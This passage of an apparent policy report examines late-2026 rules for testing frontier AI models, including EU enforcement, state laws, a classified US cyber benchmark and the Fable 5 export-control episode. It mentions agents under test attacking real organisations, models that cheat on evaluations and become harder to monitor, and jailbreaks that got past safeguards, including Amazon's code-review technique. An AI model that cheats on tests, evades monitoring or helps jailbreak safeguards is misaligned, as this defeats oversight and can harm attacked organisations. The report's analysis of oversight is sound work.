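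The incidents of July 2026, in which agents under test attacked real organisations, soon became the main concern. In September a spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

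By 6 December, the EU had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Any such investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers accidents during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's case would probably be stronger if the model was already on the market when the incident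 happened.

In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complain more broadly that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The complaint is reasonable. Article 92 gives the Commission the legal right to check test results, but the Commission would also need enough skilled staff and its own tests.

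### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties another way.

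The code singles out four kinds of risk. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't ignore one of these risks because its own safety framework leaves it out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories and Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold.

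For each risk, the company defines its own "systemic risk tiers". It must describe them in terms of a model's capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, much like the buffers in companies' existing frameworks. A template framework from METR (2025) includes a section for estimating when the company's models will reach higher tiers.

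Signatories may then proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises this rule as a "go/no-go" decision that covers development, release and use. The code sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe can be for the risk to count as acceptable, so two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both comply.

Independent outside evaluators are meant to check the company's work. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company doesn't need them if its model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Benchmarks matter for the first exception, because a company can use low scores to show that its new model is no more capable than the older one.

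The code requires that evaluators get adequate access, which may include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is more than Anthropic and OpenAI promise in their own frameworks. But the code doesn't require evaluators to be government bodies.

Before release, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable, how it tested the model and what any outside evaluators found. In some cases, a company that has submitted an interim report may send the full one up to 15 working days after release.

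It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could help the AI Office spot a badly designed test, but five is too few to reliably catch occasional cheating. At the 4.8% rate of successful cheating that CAISI found on CVE-Bench, five random samples would include an instance of it only about 22% of the time (1 − 0.952⁵).

The public sees much less. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

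CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. Most leading American developers accepted it anyway. In September 2026, the Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and France's Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

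Meta refused to sign any part of the code, calling it too restrictive, according to TechInformed. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories either, which is a significant gap because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. The Commission could order such a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

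### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping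 its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has a much higher threshold.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

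SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds but legally binds it to the rules it publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that these were missing. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that precise thresholds matter more once a law enforces them, but also that enforcement gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

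The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended act also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter rule than SB 53's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that office hires people who understand evaluations, it could matter more than the difference in fines between the two laws.

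### Bills in Congress

As of July 2026, no US federal law required developers to submit frontier models for testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Executive Order 14409 created a federal review of models with advanced cyber capabilities that June, but left participation voluntary.

The bill that had made the most progress by then would give the Commerce Department's testing centre permanent legal standing, though this would not by itself oblige companies to submit their models. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody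 yet knew the right amount.

Other proposals would make testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model. The Congressional Research Service cites another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which would mandate evaluations before deployment. That bill is mainly about discrimination by algorithms, so it would do little to test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking.

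A bipartisan draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would make the centre permanent, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. If those laws include SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whether the draft strengthens or weakens oversight would depend on whether the federal rules require at least as much.

Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This may make compulsory testing more likely, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

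### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who tests | What triggers the duty | Who sees the results | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code; the Commission may also test | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | The Commission; the public sometimes gets a summary | Yes, if it has legal grounds, but developers don't need approval in advance |
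| California's SB 53 | The developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | The public gets a summary; the state gets summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Similar to California | The public and the state, with redactions | No |
| Voluntary testing by the British and American centres | The government body | None; the developer agrees to take part | The government and the developer; the public sometimes | Not under the testing agreements |

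Because the computing thresholds differ, a dangerous model could be covered by Europe's rules for the most capable models but not by California's. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and its own tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. In Europe, the company would have to assess and reduce the risk, and the Commission could intervene if it didn't. In California, the model would not count as a frontier model, so SB 53 would not require the company to publish those test results. SB 53 would, however, require a published risk assessment for a harmless model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

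## What does the classified US cyber benchmark decide?

The classified benchmark is meant to determine which AI models the US government asks to examine before outside customers get them. It does not determine whether a company may release a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to create the benchmark. The order uses the term "covered frontier model" for any model that meets the benchmark's secret threshold.

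### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three bodies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department, whose own centre had been testing models since 2024.

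The Director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the determination means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, takes it to mean both.

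The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

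A designation therefore also marks a model as useful for defence. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

In the order's text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, though some news reports describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between the partners' access and public release, so a company could comply and release the model publicly at the same time or months later.

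Under its final clause, nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. According to Just Security, this clause was missing from an earlier draft, which Trump withdrew in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The review was also voluntary under that draft, but the draft allowed 90 days for it. A LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, calls the signed order's shorter period probably an improvement, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

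The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold.

### One model's path through the review

Suppose an American company plans to give a new model to selected banks and hospitals on 31 March, and to the public on 30 April. The table shows how the order's steps would apply to the model.

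| Stage | What the order provides | What the public doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The company may ask whether its model is covered | Which office handles the request, and whether a later version needs another test |
| Testing | The government uses its classified benchmark | The tasks, the token budget, whether safeguards are off, and who runs the tests |
| Designation | The NSA's director makes the determination | The threshold, how much the score counts, and whether the company can see the reasons or appeal |
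| Government access, 1 to 31 March | The company may give officials up to 30 days with a covered model | What starts the clock, whether officials can extend it, and what happens if they find a serious problem |
| Early access, from 31 March | The company and the government choose trusted partners | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Public release, 30 April | No further step, and no power to forbid the release | Whether officials will ask for a delay or for limits on who can use the model |

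The details of the testing stage could easily change the outcome. A larger token budget raised AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the American threshold were 8 hours, whether those models met it would depend on the token budget, so someone who knew the threshold but not the budget couldn't tell which models it covered.

The version tested also matters, because a later version may be better at hacking, as a later version of Mythos Preview probably was. A company that asks early has more time to plan, but the NSA might then test a weaker model than the one the company releases.

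The order contains no way to make a company take part, so one that never asks can skip all of these steps. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap, and adds that the criteria may be too narrow or the review too short to find the risks. It also says that a company that takes part might get closer cooperation on security with defence and civilian agencies, but may have to answer probing questions about its model's architecture and training data. Government systems would then hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which could make those systems a target.

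Open-weight models fit the process badly because nobody can recall the copies if a problem turns up after release. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials and companies discussed open-source models in August, but does not include what they concluded.

### What has become public since August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been completed by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

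Officials discussed the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google. Forlini describes the document as a draft, although the White House had called it complete. The agencies may have finished their version while still discussing with companies how to use it.

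Very little is known about the test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as an assessment of models' offensive cyber capabilities, which adds almost nothing to the text of the order. Officials have not published the threshold or any example tasks.

The list of participants is also uncertain. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But the White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, and attending a meeting doesn't commit a company to submitting a model. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

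The NSA wants access to "all" models, though the order is about a small group of them. The agency can't know whether a model meets the threshold until it has tested the model or seen good evidence from someone else, so even a narrow definition of a covered frontier model requires fairly wide access.

The government does not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model by early December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI concluded that it had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. A threshold that excluded Astra would be hard to justify, but this is only an inference from OpenAI's judgement. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

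### The pause in the testing centre's reports

The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, could have published some unclassified evidence for the public to compare with the NSA's decisions. But about a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

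The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. It also reported disagreement within the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between agencies may therefore have contributed to the pause, though the Journal's sources were anonymous and the White House did not confirm their account.

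Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 30 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter, which asks Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He defended openness largely on the grounds of competition with China, arguing that published findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

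On 17 July NIST released CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which seems to contradict the reported pause. Officials do not appear to have explained the exception. The most likely explanation is that the pause applied to American models that developers had shared in confidence, not to Chinese models that anyone could download. CAISI's joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out the same month and fits this explanation. Officials may instead have relaxed the pause because of Budd's letter, but only the timing supports that.

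Whatever the exact rule was, the centre still published some results on American models. Its GLM-5.2 report (CAISI, 2026) compares the Chinese model with American ones that were already on sale. The pause may also have changed less than the headlines suggested, since CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published before the order, was about a Chinese model too. The public mainly lost the prospect of reports on new American models, which the classified benchmark is most likely to cover.

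The centre was renamed CAISSI in the autumn, and its staff reportedly now answer informally to a White House office. Reuters relayed a report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, well before the June order. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the later plan to move three of the centre's senior staff.

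This gives Cairncross a part in both sets of tests. The NSA's director has to consult him about covered frontier models, and he reportedly helps manage CAISSI, whose publications he had helped to pause. If CAISSI's tests suggested that the NSA had set its threshold too high, he would be well placed to influence whether the public found out. There is no public evidence of such a disagreement. Reuters says CAISSI has a role in the new framework but doesn't specify the role.

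### Who tests first, Washington or London?

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a shorter explanation, "Because they're American companies".

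The request was consistent with the order if AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", which the order gives access after the US government. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. Anthropic's reasons for withholding its models are also somewhat uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the company had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

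The American position has some merit because a model that can find unknown flaws in government networks is most dangerous before anyone repairs them, and every additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. A short head start for American agencies would reduce that risk and do little harm, provided AISI still had enough time for its own tests.

A longer wait would do more harm, because AISI needs time to run its cyber tests and read the transcripts. If the company in the example gave AISI the model only on 31 March, AISI would have 30 days before the public release. It would have no time if a company released its model to partners and the public on the same day. AISI also publishes some results on American models, which CAISI has largely stopped doing. A rule that kept AISI waiting could therefore remove one of the few outside checks on a classified American judgement.

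The administration reversed its request about two weeks after it became public, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI later published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, so the institute had early access to at least one new American model that autumn. It is unclear whether the British and American evaluators now test at the same time, and Washington could make the same request again.

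### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks themselves. Publishing a realistic test of attacks on well-defended systems might reveal flaws the NSA knows about or methods it uses. It would also let developers train on the tasks, which would make the scores less meaningful.

A company that knew the exact threshold could aim to score just below it, which is another reason to keep it secret. This risk is smaller if the NSA runs the tests itself, but the agency may still need the developer's help to get a model's best performance.

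These arguments give much less support for hiding the rest of the framework, such as how long a review can last or how a company can challenge a decision. The order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so the White House chose to keep it private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that choice "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

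In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments can reasonably review powerful models before release and keep their tests classified, but she wants them to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, what standard of evidence applies and how officials reach a decision. American export controls have long worked this way. The government published limits on encryption key lengths and computer performance, so companies knew their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods secret.

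The comparison is imperfect because a company knows the length of an encryption key from its own design, but can only estimate how well a model can hack. A published description such as "can break into a defended network without help" would be open to much of the same dispute as OpenAI's thresholds. De Mooy's suggestion of a broad public screen followed by classified tests solves part of this problem, because companies would know when to expect a review without learning how to score just below the threshold.

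Outsiders also can't tell how reliably the benchmark identifies the models it should cover. Suppose it had 20 equally hard tasks and a model needed to solve at least ten to be covered. A model with a 45% chance of solving each task would reach the threshold about 41% of the time, and a stronger model with a 55% chance would miss it about 25% of the time. Adding tasks or repeating them would reduce these errors. An outside reviewer with a security clearance could check whether the NSA had done this, without revealing any of the tasks.

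The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving this job to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These non-profit bodies do research for government agencies, and several already have secure facilities and experience of both AI and cybersecurity. They don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but expects both to be manageable because the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department.

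Those contracts also limit how independent the centres would be. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre would be checking the work of an agency within the department that pays it. This would still be better than the NSA checking its own work, because outside specialists could catch technical mistakes. Outside review would be less useful if the NSA were under political pressure to include or exclude a particular company's model.

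The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would reveal nothing about the tests, and it could matter a great deal to the organisations concerned. De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access under the informal arrangements of summer 2026 at roughly 100, with no published rules for joining. A bank with early access can look for flaws in its systems before attackers get a similar tool, while a smaller competitor has to wait. De Mooy also recommends publishing annual figures on how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These would show whether reviews are rare or routine, which the public currently can't find out.

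### Is it licensing in practice?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can't treat the framework as voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider release. The think tank argues that a company is less free to refuse such a request when it has just seen a rival's models forced off the market.

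OpenAI cooperated, but RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that the White House was also pressing Meta to submit its models that month.

The Center for American Progress is especially worried about favouritism. It says that under secret rules, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The example is hypothetical, but published criteria for trusted partners would make such a decision much harder to defend.

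Others take the order's limits more seriously. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* presents it as a victory for people who want rapid AI development. Another Just Security analysis argues that the administration could not lawfully impose a general licence without authority from an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

Both sides have a point, because they are largely describing different powers. The order gives officials no right to stop a release, and a company that ignored the framework would not violate the order. But export controls rest on separate legal authority, and the government has shown that it will use them against a frontier model. The voluntary framework therefore works like a licence if companies believe that refusing to take part will lead to some other penalty, and the events of June gave them reason to believe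 so.

The same events provide very little evidence about the classified benchmark, because they happened before the agencies finished the framework. They show that officials were willing to restrict models without it. A better test would be a case in which a company refused to give the government access to a covered model and released it anyway. If the company faced no consequences, the claim that the framework is voluntary would be much more believable. No such case appears to have become public.

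De Mooy suggests a rule to distinguish the review from a licensing system, in which a company would have to wait for permission. Once the review period ended, the company could go ahead unless officials used a specific legal power to stop it and gave their reasons. The order sets a 30-day limit but doesn't specify what happens after it expires.

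## Have test results changed which models were released?

Government tests have led developers to fix safeguards, but no one has publicly given a score on a government benchmark as the reason for stopping or limiting a release. Developers' own tests have had more effect. The US government's most drastic step, a June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models off the market, came after Amazon reported a way around one model's safeguards.

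### Repairs after government tests

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American testing centres. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that CAISI, the American centre, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. CAISI built an attack that got past the agent's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

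The link between CAISI's tests and OpenAI's fixes is unusually clear here, because CAISI identified specific flaws and OpenAI repaired them within a day. But CAISI had found a weakness in the product's security, not a dangerous ability, and such a quick repair could hardly have changed the release date.

From May 2025, the UK's AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 every week, using tools unavailable to the public. Anthropic gave AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, access to its systems at several stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early access probably makes repairs more common, since a developer can change an unfinished filter much more easily than it can cancel a launch. It also hides the effect of testing from outsiders, because if AISI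 breaks a draft safeguard and the developer improves it before release, customers see only the improved version.

### Similar scores, different releases

In April 2026 Anthropic decided to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of important software. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the fallout for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. Wider access would depend on whether Anthropic could build good enough safeguards, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026).

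Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do. AISI's test results that month supported the company's concern, but Anthropic warned about possible damage without mentioning an AISI score. Anthropic and AISI could easily have reached the same view independently.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely that spring, although AISI found it about as good at cyber attacks as Mythos Preview. If AISI's scores had decided who could use a model, the two companies would probably have made similar choices. Safeguards may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners. A company that trusts its safeguards can release a model that a less confident company would hold back, even if both models score the same.

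### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's next release, on 9 June, combined the two approaches by offering two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked many harmless requests in order to catch harmful ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to Glasswing partners.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times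 and that officials had not objected.

The release lasted three days:

- On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm, by an Anthropic source's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down.
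- At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an export control order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it also covered transfers within the country and threatened penalties for violations. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Officials decided to issue the order and President Trump approved it soon after, according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

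### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The letter gave no details of the security concern, so accounts of the government's reasons come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. One told Axios that the Commerce Department acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

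An official also said that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. The official named no test or score for this capability standard. The order did not cover GPT-5.5, which had roughly reached the level AISI had measured in Mythos Preview. That exemption makes more sense if the bar was the ability of the newer Mythos 5. Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* notes that the order also did not mention GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for people who look for software flaws.

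Anthropic objected that Amazon had found only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak of this kind, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in law.

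Anthropic then tested whether Amazon's result required a model as strong as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

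A result that any of eight weaker models can produce is poor evidence of a new danger. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and also thought the government's response was out of proportion. She told the Washington Examiner that Amazon had used publicly known flaws and code with flaws planted in it.

If the flaws were simple enough for Haiku 4.5, Fable 5's results on them could not show whether the same prompts would also unlock its stronger abilities. Anthropic says the prompts unlocked only routine defensive work. Officials could not have confirmed that in a day, which is the best argument for a short pause while someone checked.

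Their other argument was that the government needed time to secure its own systems. This did not depend on Amazon's report and would have applied equally before 9 June, when officials reportedly knew about the release and did not object. The report therefore seems to have changed how urgent the risk looked to officials, though the published evidence suggests it revealed very little about the model's abilities.

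Some observers suspected other motives, unrelated to test scores. Anthropic had refused to let its products be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Albergotti raised the possibility of political retribution. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) points to worries in Washington that foreign powers could steal the weights of advanced models. Neither explanation has been proved.

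### Why the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Roughly 100 companies and federal agencies were approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, and the government relied mainly on controlling who used it.

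The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often in everyday programming. The system passed blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

CAISI tested the safeguards before the restrictions ended. Anthropic says the centre's researchers examined the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald says CAISI "tested and approved" the new ones. According to GovCon Wire, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not mention a test or a required result in that statement.

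CAISI's verdict may have helped to end the restrictions, but it gave little support for imposing them if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong. The restrictions may also have ended when they did for other reasons. Officials had said from the start that they might need a few weeks to secure government systems, and they got 18 days. Anthropic also made new commitments, including to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and a substantial amount of computing power for government research. The June dispute may therefore have increased government testing more than testing helped to settle the dispute.

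Anthropic also proposed a common way to judge jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | A more serious jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives the attacker much more than existing tools do |
| Breadth | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs little skill and few attempts |
| Ease of discovery | Is already widely known |

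Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about, but officials would still have had to decide which score justified withdrawing a product.

### GPT-5.6 and the approval of customers

On 26 June, while Anthropic was still under restrictions, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations approved by the government and delayed the wider release at the administration's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the two sides had been discussing the model since before the Anthropic order, and that the White House had been able to preview its capabilities. According to Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a source told CNN that the administration made the request because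 of the model's advanced capabilities.

Of the government's interventions in 2026, this one is most closely connected to capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and used about a third as many output tokens. That fits the official's remark about models at Mythos level, but no official is known to have cited the benchmark.

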